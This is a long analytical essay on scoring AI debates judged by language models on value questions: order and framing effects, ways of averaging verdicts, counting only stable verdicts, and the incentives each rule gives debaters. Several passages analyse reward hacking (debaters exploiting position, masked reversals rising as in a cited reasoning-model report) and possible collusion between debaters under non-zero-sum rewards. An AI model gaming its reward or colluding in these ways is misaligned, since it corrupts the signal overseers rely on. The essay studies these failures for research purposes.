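Averaging over orders does not remove the influence of wording. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), researchers trained a model on moral arguments that it scored itself. Its verdicts became consistent under reordering, but the share of cases in which it accepted a user's framing rose from 5.2% to 7.5%. The share also rose when measured with a separate judge model, though that model flagged framing at a very different rate.

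Suppose Ban wins with probability 0.6 under one wording and 0.3 under another, after averaging over orders. The mean is 0.45, so Keep wins. Then someone adds two paraphrases of the first wording, and Ban gets 0.6 under each of them too. The mean becomes (0.6 + 0.6 + 0.6 + 0.3) / 4 = 0.525, and Ban wins. The judge's verdicts on the original wordings haven't changed, but the first wording, counting its paraphrases, now has three-quarters of the weight instead of half. The person who writes the list can move the result almost anywhere between 0.3 and 0.6 by choosing how many paraphrases of each wording to include.

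A pair of speeches has exactly two orders, and exchanging Ban and Keep turns one into the other, so any unequal weighting would favour one side. The eight transcripts of a three-round debate also form a complete list with this symmetry. The wordings of a question, by contrast, cannot all be listed, and there is no obvious reason to weight them equally.

Adding paraphrases of a frame also increases its weight in the average without adding much variety. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that four models' verdicts were fairly robust to superficial changes but highly sensitive to changes in point of view. A city could describe the car ban from the point of view of a plumber with a van or a child walking to school. The options would be the same, but each description would emphasize different harms. Choosing whose points of view to include is therefore partly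 a judgment about whose interests matter, which is close to what the debate was supposed to settle.

One way to limit this influence is to use opposed pairs of questions, such as "Should the city ban private cars from its centre?" and "Should the city keep allowing private cars in its centre?" Ban argues for "yes" under the first wording and "no" under the second. Exchanging the sides turns one question into the other, so equal weights are as natural here as for orders. Including both wordings is worthwhile because *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance* (2026) found that models' views on moral dilemmas often changed with the polarity of the question (for example, "should they" or "should they not").

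Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested opposed pairs on twenty moral dilemmas with ten models in 23 configurations. Let p₊ be the probability that a model endorses one course of action when that means answering "yes", and p₋ the probability when it means answering "no". Huang measures the model's stance and the pull of the frame as

stance = p₊ + p₋ − 1

pull = p₊ − p₋

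The stance is the averaged verdict stretched to run from −1 to 1. The pull is the counterpart of the order gap.

With reasoning turned off and "yes" printed before "no", Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a pull of −0.91 towards answering "no", nearly the largest possible. By also reversing the printed options, Huang split this into −0.70 towards the word "no" and −0.21 towards the last option. Averaging over the two questions alone would have left the printed order unbalanced.

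A small pull can also hide a larger bias. With no reasoning, GPT-5.6-Luna had a pull of only −0.08 on the yes/no questions. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced the labels and their positions. In this test, the model favoured whichever answer affirmed the question, by 0.42. An opposed pair can therefore balance the frames without showing how strongly they affect the judge.

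Even so, averaging seems to recover something fairly stable. Huang let the models state their decisions in their own words, had another model classify them, and compared the results with the averaged yes/no stances. The median correlation across configurations was 0.87. Frames had the largest effect on dilemmas where a model was close to undecided, and almost no effect where it had a firm view. If debate judges behave the same way, the choice of frames will matter most on evenly balanced value questions.

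Averaging over opposed questions still requires choosing which pair to use. "Should the city protect people on foot from traffic?" and "Should the city protect residents' right to drive home?" are also roughly opposed, but they could produce a different average from the plainer pair. Each contains a loaded phrase, and the more loaded one may skew the average.

The developers could instead give Ban and Keep each a veto over the wording. Neither side could then include a question that the other considers loaded, or add paraphrases to the list unnoticed. But the sides may reject every wording, or agree only on one so bland that it hides a real consequence of the ban. Giving each side one wording of its own avoids the deadlock, though it favours the side that is better at writing slogans.

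A third approach is to fix a sampling rule before anyone sees a verdict. For example, the developers could have a particular model write twenty versions of every question and draw four at random. This stops them from adding wordings until their preferred side wins. But the weights then depend on which wordings the model tends to produce. If fifteen of the twenty versions are close copies of the original question, the original will dominate the average. The developers could group close copies and give each group equal weight, which would keep the example at (0.6 + 0.3) / 2 = 0.45 however many paraphrases someone added. They would still have to decide what counts as a close copy.

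I would start with opposed pairs that both sides have approved, and use a sampling rule when there are too many questions to negotiate each one.

### Votes, probabilities or log-odds

The developers also have to decide what to average. The crudest option is to reduce each order to a majority verdict. In the car ban example, Ban wins one order 6–2 and loses the other 3–5, so its average is 0.5, which ignores the margins. Averaging all sixteen votes takes the margins into account. Ban gets 9 of the 16 votes, or 0.5625, which is the same as the mean of the two probabilities.

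Taking only one vote per order also produces many draws. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, had three language models compare 1,120 pairs of answers in both orders. The two verdicts differed on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama3-8B-Instruct. Some of these mismatches involved a tie in one order, but when a judge picks whichever answer is shown first both times, its votes average exactly 0.5, however strong its underlying preference.

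Averaging log-odds undoes the shrinkage when the position effect is symmetric. In the example with q = 1 and b = 2, the log-odds of 3 and −1 average to 1, which converts back to the original probability of 0.73. For the car ban, the result is 0.573 instead of 0.5625, a negligible difference. The two debaters' rewards still add up to 1 after the mean is converted back to a probability. Cai and colleagues prefer log-odds partly because averaged probabilities generally can't be explained by giving each option a single score. This is one case of a wider problem with averages across linked questions.

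However, log-odds cause problems with small samples. If all eight votes go to Ban, the log-odds are infinite. A common remedy is to add half a vote to each side, which gives ln(8.5 / 0.5) = 2.83. With eighty unanimous votes, the same remedy gives 5.08, so the reward depends heavily on how many votes the developers collected.

With two equally weighted verdicts, averaging probabilities and averaging log-odds always give the same winner. If the verdicts give Ban probabilities p₁ and p₂, the mean probability is above one half exactly when p₁ is greater than 1 − p₂, which is also exactly when the two log-odds add up to more than zero. With three or more verdicts, the two methods can give different winners. Suppose Ban gets 0.98, 0.3 and 0.2 under three wordings. The mean probability is 0.49, so Keep wins if we average probabilities, but Ban wins if we average log-odds, because the mean log-odds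 corresponds to a probability of 0.63.

Averaging log-odds gives nearly unanimous verdicts extra weight, so it is risky across frames, where one heavily loaded wording could outweigh two others. Averaging probabilities limits how much any single wording can contribute. If the developers want to preserve margins, they can average log-odds over the two orders within each frame, using enough votes to avoid unanimity by chance, then convert the results to probabilities and average those over the frames.

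## Counting only verdicts that survive reordering

Averaging produces a winner unless the two sides tie exactly, even when the judge's verdict changes with the order. In the car ban debate, most votes went to whichever side came first, but the average still gave Ban a narrow win. Developers who don't trust such a win can count only stable verdicts, those that are the same under every order and frame tested, a rule that excludes the car ban debate.

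Counting only stable verdicts leaves some questions unanswered. Coverage is the share of questions with a stable verdict. Research on judges that can abstain uses the word in nearly the same way. *Trust or Escalate* (2024), for example, defines coverage as the share of comparisons that a language model judges without abstaining, and trades it off against how often those judgments match human ones.

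In return, relying on stable verdicts requires a weaker assumption about the judge. We can calculate q, the judge's preference for Ban without order effects, from two verdicts only if coming first helps both sides equally. But if we assume only that coming first never hurts a side, Ban's log-odds are at least q when it comes first and at most q when it comes second. q therefore lies between the two measured values, so if both favour Ban, q does too. (The same argument works for a judge who always leans towards the second speaker.) In the earlier example of the vivid street scene, where averaging picked the wrong winner, requiring agreement would have given no verdict, which is better. However, neither method protects against a bonus that one side gets in both orders.

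### What a reversal is worth

The developers still have to decide how to score the debaters when reordering reverses the verdict. They can call it a tie and give each side half a point, give both sides zero, or drop the question. They can also pick a winner at random, as does the judge described in *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026), which compares solutions in both orders, when its two verdicts disagree. On average, that also gives each side half a point.

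With one vote in each order, Ban's reward under each rule is:

| Vote with Ban first | Vote with Keep first | Average of the votes | Reversal worth ½ | Reversal worth 0 | Reversal dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | Ban | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ban | Keep | ½ | ½ | 0 | No reward |
| Keep | Ban | ½ | ½ | 0 | No reward |
| Keep | Keep | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The third and fourth columns are identical because, with two orders, one yes-or-no verdict in each and ties worth one half, counting only the verdicts that survive reordering gives the same result as averaging. Developers who choose this version because it sounds stricter therefore end up with the same training target.

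The other two rules do give different results. If p₁ and p₂ are Ban's chances of winning a vote when Ban comes first and second, scoring a reversal as zero for both sides gives Ban an average of p₁ × p₂ and Keep an average of (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂). For the car ban these are 0.28 and 0.16. Neither side gets the remaining 0.56, so the game is no longer constant-sum, which changes the debaters' incentives.

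If the developers drop reversals, Ban wins 0.28 / (0.28 + 0.16) = 64% of the pairs that are left, compared with an averaged verdict of 56%. Dropping reversals adds the two log-odds together:

log-odds among surviving pairs = (q + b) + (q − b) = 2q

Counting only verdicts that survive reordering cancels a position effect b of equal size in both orders, but it also doubles the judge's preference q. In the earlier example with q = 1 and b = 2, averaging shrank Ban's probability from 0.73 to 0.61. Dropping pairs whose verdicts reverse raises it to 0.88 and discards 71% of the pairs. A model trained to predict the surviving verdicts would learn to be overconfident.

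Counting only stable verdicts also stops being equivalent to averaging when there are more than two presentations. If Ban wins seven of the eight possible transcripts of a three-round debate, its average is 0.875. But because the result isn't unanimous, there is no stable verdict, and Ban gets half a point, the same as if it had won four. Adding paraphrases can flip the side an average favors, whereas under a unanimity rule it can only remove a stable verdict. Even so, one sufficiently loaded wording could leave any question without a verdict.

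Finally, the two targets differ if the developers use a statistical model that gives ties their own probability. Suppose Ban wins 8 comparisons, Keep wins 2 and 10 are reversals. Counting each reversal as half a win gives Ban 13 out of 20, or 65%. With a separate parameter for reversals, the developers can estimate Ban's strength from the ten decisive results alone, which gives 80%.

A verdict that reverses when the speakers swap order can earn each side the same half point as a declared tie without meaning the same thing. In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) had five language models judge debates on moral dilemmas and other questions that divide people. The judges read each debate in both orders and could declare a tie, and the team measured neutrality by the share of declared ties. A judge that always picked the first speaker would score zero on neutrality,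 even though it would give each side half a point on average, as a judge that always declared a tie would.

### When chance looks like an order effect

A judge can reverse its verdict without being sensitive to order. If a judge picks Ban 70% of the time regardless of order or frame, two of its votes disagree with probability 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the developers test six combinations of order and frame with one vote each, all six match with probability 0.7⁶ + 0.3⁶, or about 12%. They might conclude that presentation heavily sways the judge, when it has a fairly clear preference and some randomness.

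For two orders, the chance of a reversal depends on the averaged verdict m and the order gap g:

chance of a reversal = 2m(1 − m) + g²/2

For the car ban, the reversal rate is 0.49 + 0.07 = 0.56. A judge with the same average and no order gap would reverse almost as often, 49% of the time. Developers can learn very little about the effect of order from single-vote reversal rates unless they also know how often the judge disagrees with itself on an unchanged transcript.

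They can find out by having the judge read each order twice. On the car ban, two votes with Ban first disagree 37.5% of the time and two votes with Keep first disagree 46.9% of the time, an average of 42.2%. Votes from different orders disagree 56.3% of the time, which is 14.1 percentage points more. This excess equals the square of the order gap (0.375² = 0.141) for any p₁ and p₂. Averaged over many questions, it estimates the mean squared gap, even with only two votes per order on each question.

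Taking a majority of several votes removes much of the chance variation. With nine votes per presentation, the judge who favours Ban 70% of the time returns a majority for Ban about 90% of the time. Two majorities then disagree in 18% of cases, compared with 42% for single votes, and six all match in 54%, compared with 12%.

However, a majority shows only whether the judge's probability is above or below one half. A judge who gives Ban 0.98 when it comes first and 0.52 when it comes second has a stable verdict for Ban, despite a larger order gap than in the car ban. *SCOPE* (2026) instead averages the judge's probabilities over both orders and abstains when the result is too close to one half. That test would reject a judge who gives Ban 0.55 in both orders before one who gives it 0.98 and 0.45. Requiring a stable verdict would keep the first judge and reject the second, whose verdict changes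 with the order.

### Training a judge to reverse less often

Developers can also try to reduce reversals by training the judge. Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained Llama models at Meta to reason about two answers before choosing the better one. Each of the 22,000 training pairs had a known winner. For mathematics problems, the worse answer was wrong. For ordinary user requests, the worse answer was a reply to a distorted version of the request. The judge saw every pair in both orders. One version earned a reward for each correct verdict, and another only when both verdicts on a pair were correct.

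The team tested the judges on 12,700 pairs of answers that a program could check, in subjects including mathematics, science and coding. The judges always generated the most likely next word, so random sampling did not cause the reversals. The table shows the results for the models with 8 billion parameters, and its last three columns are calculated from the first two.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Reversals or ties | Coverage | Accuracy where covered | Score with reversals and ties worth ½ |
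|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, compares answers | 30.2% | 44.1% | 55.9% | 54% | 52.3% |
| Rewarded for each correct verdict | 39.1% | 36.8% | 63.2% | 62% | 57.5% |
| Rewarded only if right in both orders | 43.9% | 28.7% | 71.3% | 62% | 58.3% |
| Trained to score answers separately | 53.8% | 9.4% | 90.6% | 59% | 58.5% |

Researchers call the first column consistent accuracy. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes it as one of the two usual measures for judges that compare pairs. The stricter reward raised consistent accuracy by 4.8 percentage points. But reversals fell by 8.1 points, so about 3.3 points' worth of pairs went from reversals to being wrong in both orders. The judge became more consistent, but its accuracy within a single order did not improve (it went from 59.2% to 58.4% in one order and from 58.4% to 58.2% in the other).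 On a value question, nobody could tell the pairs that became right in both orders from those that became wrong in both.

The stricter reward also reduced reversals less on JudgeBench, a set of 350 difficult pairs, where they fell only from 27.7% to 26.0%. Using a larger model helped more. With 70 billion parameters and the ordinary reward, the judge reversed on 21.9% of the 12,700 pairs.

### Scoring each side separately

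The last row of the table comes from a judge that scored each answer separately from 0 to 10, with the higher score winning. Its verdicts are order-invariant because it never saw two answers together. Whitehouse and colleagues trained this judge on the same pairs, rewarding it whenever the better answer got the higher score.

Its consistent accuracy was almost ten points higher than the best 8-billion-parameter judge that compared answers. Most of this advantage comes from deciding more pairs. It was also wrong more often, on 36.8% of all pairs, compared with about 27% for the comparing judge. If each tie or reversal earns half a point, the two judges score almost the same, at 58.5% and 58.3%. The 70-billion-parameter versions also score within half a point of each other when counted this way. Consistent accuracy gives no credit for a reversal, so it favours any method that forces a decision.

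Separate scoring also fits debate poorly. Debate is meant to expose mistakes, and a judge who reads only Ban's speeches can't see where Keep has exposed one. The judge could instead read the whole debate and then score each side, but one side's speeches would again come first.

Judges often reach different verdicts when they score answers separately than when they compare them, so separate scores are not simply a cleaner measure of the same preference. In *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), eight existing models reached the same verdict both ways on only 46% to 61% of the test cases. A model that the team trained partly for this agreement reached 65.5%.

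On value questions, the two methods may measure different things. Judges in the experiment by Radharapu and colleagues also scored short essays for each side one at a time. The team read the judges' explanations and found that judges often gave equal scores when both positions were well argued, and gave more weight to reasoning and presentation than to the position itself. If Ban and Keep both wrote excellent essays, the scores would not indicate whether to ban cars.

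### Consistency without an answer key

The stricter reward in J1 required the two verdicts to match and be correct. On a value question, developers could reward only the match. A judge that always sided with the debater who wanted change would then earn the full reward and reach 100% coverage without reading the debate. On J1's pairs, by contrast, a rule unrelated to answer quality would have been right only about half the time.

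A judge with strong opinions about the topic could produce nearly the same result less obviously. Radharapu and colleagues tried different models as debaters and found that each judge's rate of declared ties barely changed. They conclude that judges keep their initial stance whoever is debating. A stable tie rate doesn't establish this, since individual verdicts can change while the number of ties stays the same. But it fits Carro and colleagues' suspicion that their judge agreed with itself largely because of its prior leanings. The training run on moral arguments described earlier is another reason for caution, because its model became consistent under reordering while accepting users' framing more often.

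Coverage is of little use without a test of whether the judge uses the arguments. The developers could replace the winning side's speeches with speeches from an unrelated debate and ask for a new verdict. If the judge still picks the same side, the original speeches probably didn't persuade it. If a judge has high coverage but often fails this test, its verdicts mostly reflect its own opinion.

### Unambiguous choice in welfare economics

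Economists face a similar problem when they use people's choices to judge what is better for them. A diner who orders whichever dish is at the top of the menu hasn't revealed which dish they prefer. In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose a strict criterion, which is roughly that option x is better than option y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. In the working-paper version (2008), they call features such as the presentation of the options "ancillary conditions", which may affect the choice but shouldn't affect an outsider's assessment of it.

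Bernheim and Rangel's main argument for the criterion is that it never overrules a choice. If a person picks y from a set under any of the conditions considered, the criterion won't rank another option in that set above y. They also prove that any criterion that ranks more pairs of options must sometimes overrule the person. Averaging does so in the car ban case, where it makes Ban the winner although the judge chose Keep when Keep came first.

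They considered following the majority of conditions instead, but found two problems. There is no natural way to count conditions, because anyone can add more by making small variations, as with the paraphrases of the car ban question. And people may understand their options best in the rare condition. The first problem doesn't arise for the two orders of a debate, but the second could. If judges understand Keep's objections only after they have heard Ban's plan, the verdict with Ban first deserves more weight.

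Bernheim and Rangel's criterion guarantees that there are no cycles, but this guarantee fails in ordinary two-sided debates. Suppose a third debater, Toll, proposes charging cars to enter the centre, and the stable verdicts are Ban over Keep, Keep over Toll and Toll over Ban. A person offered all three options would have to choose one, but each option loses to another, so the criterion would forbid every choice. The proof that cycles can't happen therefore depends on a choice from all three options, and two-sided debates only include choices from pairs.

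Salant and Rubinstein (2008) study the version based on pairs in *(A, f)*. In their model, a choice depends on a set of alternatives A and a frame f, such as the order of candidates on a ballot. They rank x above y if the person chooses x from the pair in every frame, which for two debaters is the same as a stable verdict. To rule out cycles, they need extra conditions on how choices from different sets relate to each other. They also warn that some apparent frames contain relevant information. If one wording of the car ban question reminds the judge of a real consequence that the other leaves out, changing the verdict may be reasonable.

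### The problem of silence

The usual objection to such a ranking is that it often leaves options unranked. Bernheim and Rangel concede that it can be "extremely coarse" when choices conflict badly, and that adding conditions can only make it coarser. Bernheim replies in *Behavioral Welfare Economics* that, under useful theories of behaviour, people's choices are coherent enough for the ranking to be informative. That is an empirical claim about shoppers and savers, and it may not hold for judges of value questions.

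A judge whose verdict reverses with the order may also have a preference. Salant and Rubinstein describe a person who goes through a list and takes the first option that is good enough. The person's choice between any two satisfactory options switches when their order is reversed, so they rank as equal even if the person values one much more. A debate judge who accepts the first adequate case would reverse in the same way, even when they prefer one side. Dropping the question would lose that preference, and scoring it as a tie would teach a predictor that the sides are equal.

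Bernheim and Rangel suggest making the ranking more complete by excluding choices that people made while misunderstanding their options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, but this isn't evidence that they want to be hit by a car. Developers could similarly discard a verdict if the judge's explanation credits Ban with a claim that Keep made. They would have to apply this check to both orders without knowing who won, because otherwise they could use it to choose the winner.

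### Which value questions remain

If the position effect is symmetric and the developers collect enough votes to average out chance, a verdict is stable only when the judge's preference is stronger than the position effect. In log-odds, the judge's preference on the car ban is 0.29 and the position effect is 0.80, so that question drops out. If a judge had the same position effect on a whole set of questions, with preferences spread evenly between −2 and 2, coverage would be 60%. On every remaining question, the judge would choose one side at least 69% of the time if order had no effect. The excluded questions would be the closer ones, where a good argument is most likely to change the judge's mind.

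Only rough figures exist for real value questions. In 2025, Carro and colleagues selected questions with a paraphrase test that required unanimity across four models, and just under half of the questions passed. On those questions, the earlier upper bound on reversals implies that at least 69% of the simultaneous debates had a stable verdict. But requiring all 24 verdicts on a question to match would have removed every question. Although that would have been an unfair test of order alone, it shows how quickly requiring unanimity can eliminate a set of questions.

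The surviving questions are probably also more likely to be ones for which judges have a ready-made rule. Radharapu and colleagues report that their judges often chose to save the larger number of people in moral dilemmas and relied on constitutional precedent in American political disputes. A judge can apply such a rule whatever the order, but no obvious rule of this kind settles the car ban. Training only on stable verdicts could therefore have debaters practise mostly on questions that the judge settles by rule rather than by weighing one good against another.

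The developers could send the unstable questions to people instead of dropping them. *Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) describes a judge that returns both options when it is uncertain and leaves the choice to human evaluators. This would restore coverage, but people would be judging the questions where order is most likely to matter, and the detective debates suggested that order affects human judges too. The developers would need to know how many of the human verdicts were stable, which is harder to estimate because a person who has heard a debate once can't judge it afresh in the other order.

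## What each target teaches the debaters

The comparisons so far assumed fixed speeches, but the speeches change during training because the debaters learn to write whatever earns the most reward. A target can treat both orders equally and still reward speeches that work much better in one order than in the other.

### Two ways to argue for the ban

Suppose Ban can argue in two ways. The steady case consists of traffic counts and a plan for extra buses, and it wins 60% of the time whether the judge reads it first or second. The vivid case opens with a child cycling to school along an empty street. It wins 95% of the time when the judge reads it first, but only 35% when the judge has already read Keep's objections. Ban has to write one speech for both orders, and the judge votes once in each. If the two votes are independent, Ban earns:

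| Scoring rule | Steady case | Vivid case |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the two verdicts | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Win rate among stable verdicts | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| Reversal worth 0 to both sides | 0.36 | 0.33 |

Under averaging, Ban does better with the vivid case. The advantage is larger if only stable verdicts count, even though the vivid case produces more reversals (63.5% of pairs, compared with 48%). Most of Ban's losses with the vivid case happen in only one of the two orders, so they are excluded as reversals. Ban loses in both orders only about 3% of the time.

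The steady case earns more than the vivid case only when a reversal earns neither side anything, and the margin is small. If the vivid case won 38% of the time when it went second, instead of 35%, it would earn slightly more than the steady case under this rule too.

The two votes may not be independent, since the same judge brings the same opinions to both. Correlation between the votes changes the margins but not the ranking. With the strongest possible correlation, the steady case never causes a reversal. If reversals are worth zero, it then scores 0.60 and the vivid case scores 0.35. The vivid case still wins a larger share of its stable verdicts, 88% compared with 60% for the steady case.

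The vivid case may be the better argument. If the position effect is symmetric in log-odds, a judge free of order effects would choose it 76% of the time. But the developers can't confirm that symmetry from two win rates, so they can't tell whether averaging has taught Ban to argue better or to depend on a favorable position in the order.

### Why dropping reversals encourages them

In policy-gradient training, the usual kind, dropping a reversal has the same effect on the debater as giving it a reward equal to the baseline, so it isn't neutral in the way that never holding the debate would be. Policy-gradient methods sample several speeches and subtract a baseline, often the group's average reward, from each speech's reward. They then make the speech more or less likely in proportion to the difference, which is called the advantage. A speech that earns exactly the baseline has an advantage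 of zero, so it has no effect on the update. The software drops a speech by masking it, which also sets its advantage to zero.

Suppose Ban mostly uses the steady case and the software calculates the baseline from stable verdicts only. The baseline is then 0.69, so each reversal is in effect worth 0.69 to Ban, which is more than a tie. Counting reversals at that value, the two cases earn

steady: 0.36 + 0.48 × 0.69 = 0.69

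vivid: 0.33 + 0.635 × 0.69 = 0.77

As training moves Ban towards the vivid case, the baseline rises towards 0.91, which makes reversals even more valuable. The steady case would have the advantage only if the baseline were below about 0.18, which could happen early in training if most of Ban's other speeches lose.

This has also happened with a different kind of dropped sample. In *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, He, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with a limit on answer length. Answers that hit the limit were cut off before their conclusion, and the team compared ways of scoring them. When the team masked the cut-off answers and left them out of the baseline, accuracy among the finished answers rose, but the share of cut-off answers also rose steadily and overall accuracy fell. The team says this appears to be a form of reward hacking. Masking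 the cut-off answers but keeping them in the baseline gave results in between, and in the end the team scored them as zero.

*Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern in models that write code. Masking more of the over-length answers made answers grow faster and settle closer to the limit, though masking only 30% of the eligible answers made them grow about as fast as masking them all. The effect may be slower in debate, because a model controls the length of its answers directly, whereas a debater can cause a reversal only through the judge's reaction.

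He and colleagues explain their result by splitting overall accuracy into the share of answers that finish and the accuracy of those answers. When a reversal is worth zero, the reward splits the same way, into coverage times the win rate among stable verdicts. That gives 0.52 × 0.69 = 0.36 for the steady case and 0.365 × 0.91 = 0.33 for the vivid one. With masking, debaters are rewarded only for the win rate, not for coverage.

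### When a reversal costs both sides

Giving both sides zero for a reversal keeps the pressure on coverage, but the rewards no longer add up to a constant. If m is Ban's averaged verdict and g is the order gap, then

Ban's reward = m² − g²/4

Keep's reward = (1 − m)² − g²/4

The order gap lowers each debater's reward by g²/4, so both gain by narrowing it, which is what the developers want. But their combined reward also grows as m moves away from one half, that is, as debates become more one-sided.

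Suppose two equally good debaters face a judge with no order effect. Each wins half the votes, so each earns 0.25 per question on average. Now suppose Keep gives up on every odd-numbered question and Ban gives up on every even-numbered one. Each then earns 1 on half the questions and 0 on the rest, an average of 0.5. Their average reward has doubled and every verdict is stable, but the judge hears only one serious case on each question.

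Kovařík and Carey (2019) warn about this kind of arrangement in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* They argue that without zero-sum rewards, debaters may have a reason to avoid exposing each other, for example under a rule that penalises both when a debate is inconclusive. It is unclear whether training would lead to such an arrangement. Keep loses 0.25 by giving up in any single debate, so an algorithm that credits each side only with its own reward would discourage giving up. The risk is greater if the algorithm pools the two rewards, or if one model plays both sides, as in Kenton and colleagues' mathematics run, and learns a habit that suits both roles.

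Some researchers want debaters to share an interest. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) proves that learning can go worse when debaters compete than when they cooperate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proposes a collaborative protocol in which debaters fill gaps in each other's evidence and point out weaknesses on both sides. But its theoretical model rewards each debater for the information it adds about the correct answer, which a value question doesn't have. Zero for reversals would give Ban and Keep a shared interest in keeping the judge from changing sides, which they could do by informing the judge or by appealing to a prejudice.

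The developers might instead try to punish order dependence while keeping the total at 1, by taking points from Ban and giving them to Keep. But the order gap is always the same for both sides, so the developers can't tell from one debate whose speech caused it. Keep could even gain those points by writing an order-dependent speech itself. To find the cause, the developers would have to pair each of Ban's speeches with several of Keep's, and each of Keep's with several of Ban's.

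### What an order gap can reveal

Kovařík and Carey also analyse what happens when both debaters argue as well as possible. In their simplest model, the question has a true answer between 0 and 1, and the world consists of a long list of facts. Each debater picks an answer, then they take turns revealing one true fact at a time. The judge updates a belief by the rules of probability, but treats the facts as if nobody had selected them. Each debater's reward is the distance from the judge's final belief to the opponent's answer, minus the distance from that belief to the debater's own answer.

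Take the factual part of the car ban, and ask how likely a ban is to reduce shop takings. Ban answers 0.3 and Keep answers 0.7. Suppose that with best play the judge ends up at 0.2 if Ban speaks second and at 0.8 if Keep does. When Ban is second, its reward is

|0.2 − 0.7| − |0.2 − 0.3| = 0.4

By the same calculation, Keep gets 0.4 when it speaks second. In general, the second speaker gains |a₁ − a₂|, the distance between the two answers, if both answers lie between the judge's two possible final beliefs.

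Tossing a coin to decide who speaks first makes the game symmetric, so neither debater has an advantage, but it doesn't make the answers accurate. Every answer from 0.2 to 0.8 earns the same on average, so the debaters have no reason to choose the true one. The order gap δ is the distance between the two final beliefs, here 0.6. If the truth is 0.5, the midpoint, a debater who plays perfectly can be wrong by 0.3. If the truth is anywhere else, the largest possible error is greater. So with an order gap of δ, the largest possible error is at least δ/2.

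Kovařík and Carey draw the practical rule that a debate is probably a poor guide to the truth if reversing the order changes the rewards a lot. Averaging hides the difference between the two verdicts, but developers who train on the average can still store the verdicts separately, which requires nothing extra.

The gap between the verdicts in the two orders should be stored for each question, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out in an average. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) had twelve language models compare pairs of responses in both orders. Qwen3-32B showed almost no overall preference for either position (−0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1), yet it kept its verdict after the swap in only 68.1% of comparisons. Some of those changes were probably chance, since each model gave only one verdict per order.

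In Kovařík and Carey's model, the gap arises because the second speaker can choose its last fact after seeing everything the opponent has revealed. Showing a judge finished speeches in two orders doesn't measure this advantage, so a debate could pass that test and still favour whoever speaks last. A value question may also have no true answer, in which case δ/2 would no longer give the size of a mistake, though a large gap would still show that the result depends heavily on speaking order.

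A small gap is much less informative. Kovařík and Carey study a case in which each argument is independent evidence, so its strength doesn't depend on what the judge has already heard. The strengths add up in log-odds, and the order makes no difference. Suppose Ban has six arguments worth 0.5 each, Keep has two worth 1 each, and each side has time for two. A judge who starts undecided ends at (2 × 0.5) − (2 × 1) = −1, which is a probability of 0.27 for Ban. With all eight arguments, the total would be +1, or 0.73. The verdict is the same in any order, but it is wrong because Ban had time for only two of its six arguments.

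The judge's error can be as large as possible without any gap between the verdicts in the two orders. Suppose a claim is true only if eleven conditions all hold, and the judge thinks each very unlikely until someone demonstrates it. A debater with ten turns can't demonstrate them all, and the opponent only has to talk about something else. Even if the claim is true, the judge rejects it in both orders. Moral arguments may be vulnerable in the same way if they depend on many steps and the objection to them is short.

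### Training on verdicts in both orders

The closest experiment on moral questions is Google DeepMind's *Consistency Is Not Validity* (October 2026), which trained a model on verdicts in both orders and scored reversals as ties. The model wrote separate arguments about the same dilemma, and a judge ranked them. The arguments didn't respond to each other as they would in a two-sided debate.

The dilemmas came from four novels, including *Les Misérables* and *Moby-Dick*. A larger model extracted 185 conflicts between two duties, and a logic program kept the 156 in which a person could fulfil either duty but not both. The researchers paired each dilemma with five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and care ethics, which gave 780 prompts. For each prompt, a small Gemma-4 model wrote eight arguments from that theory's viewpoint.

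The same model then judged all 28 pairs of arguments in both orders, making 56 judgments per prompt. A statistical model turned the results into a strength score for each argument, with ties pulling two scores together. An argument that won only when it came first therefore counted as about equal to its rival. As when a reversal earns half a point, an argument was not penalized for depending on its position as long as it won in the other half of the comparisons.

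The researchers first tested the judge on 15,000 pairs of arguments that people had written and others had rated. When the small model chose the same argument in both orders, it agreed with the human ratings 78.5% of the time, compared with 80.4% for a much larger Gemma model. The models differed mainly in how often they reached a stable verdict. The small model left 33.5% of pairs unresolved, mostly because its choice changed with the order, and the larger one left 10.7%. Both models' agreement with the ratings was near chance when people rated the two arguments almost equally, and above 93% when people strongly preferred one. The larger model also agreed with three expert raters about as well as the experts agreed with each other, but it didn't supply the reward.

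After training, the researchers tested the model on new tasks. One set had ambiguous moral dilemmas with the options in both orders. Another used posts from people asking for advice, and measured how often the model sided with whoever was telling the story and how often it accepted the user's framing of the problem. In a third, the model had to identify the morals of fables. The last column shows results for the original model with four well-chosen examples in its prompt and no extra training.

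| Measure | Before training | After training | Four examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversals on ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Sycophancy (siding with the narrator) | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Acceptance of the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Accuracy on fables | 56.5% | 53.4% | – |

Reversals fell by more than half, but none of the other measures clearly improved. The framing figures come from the models' own scoring, and the larger Gemma model's figure rose from 54.3% to 58.6%. On the fables, which had reference answers, the model got worse by about three percentage points.

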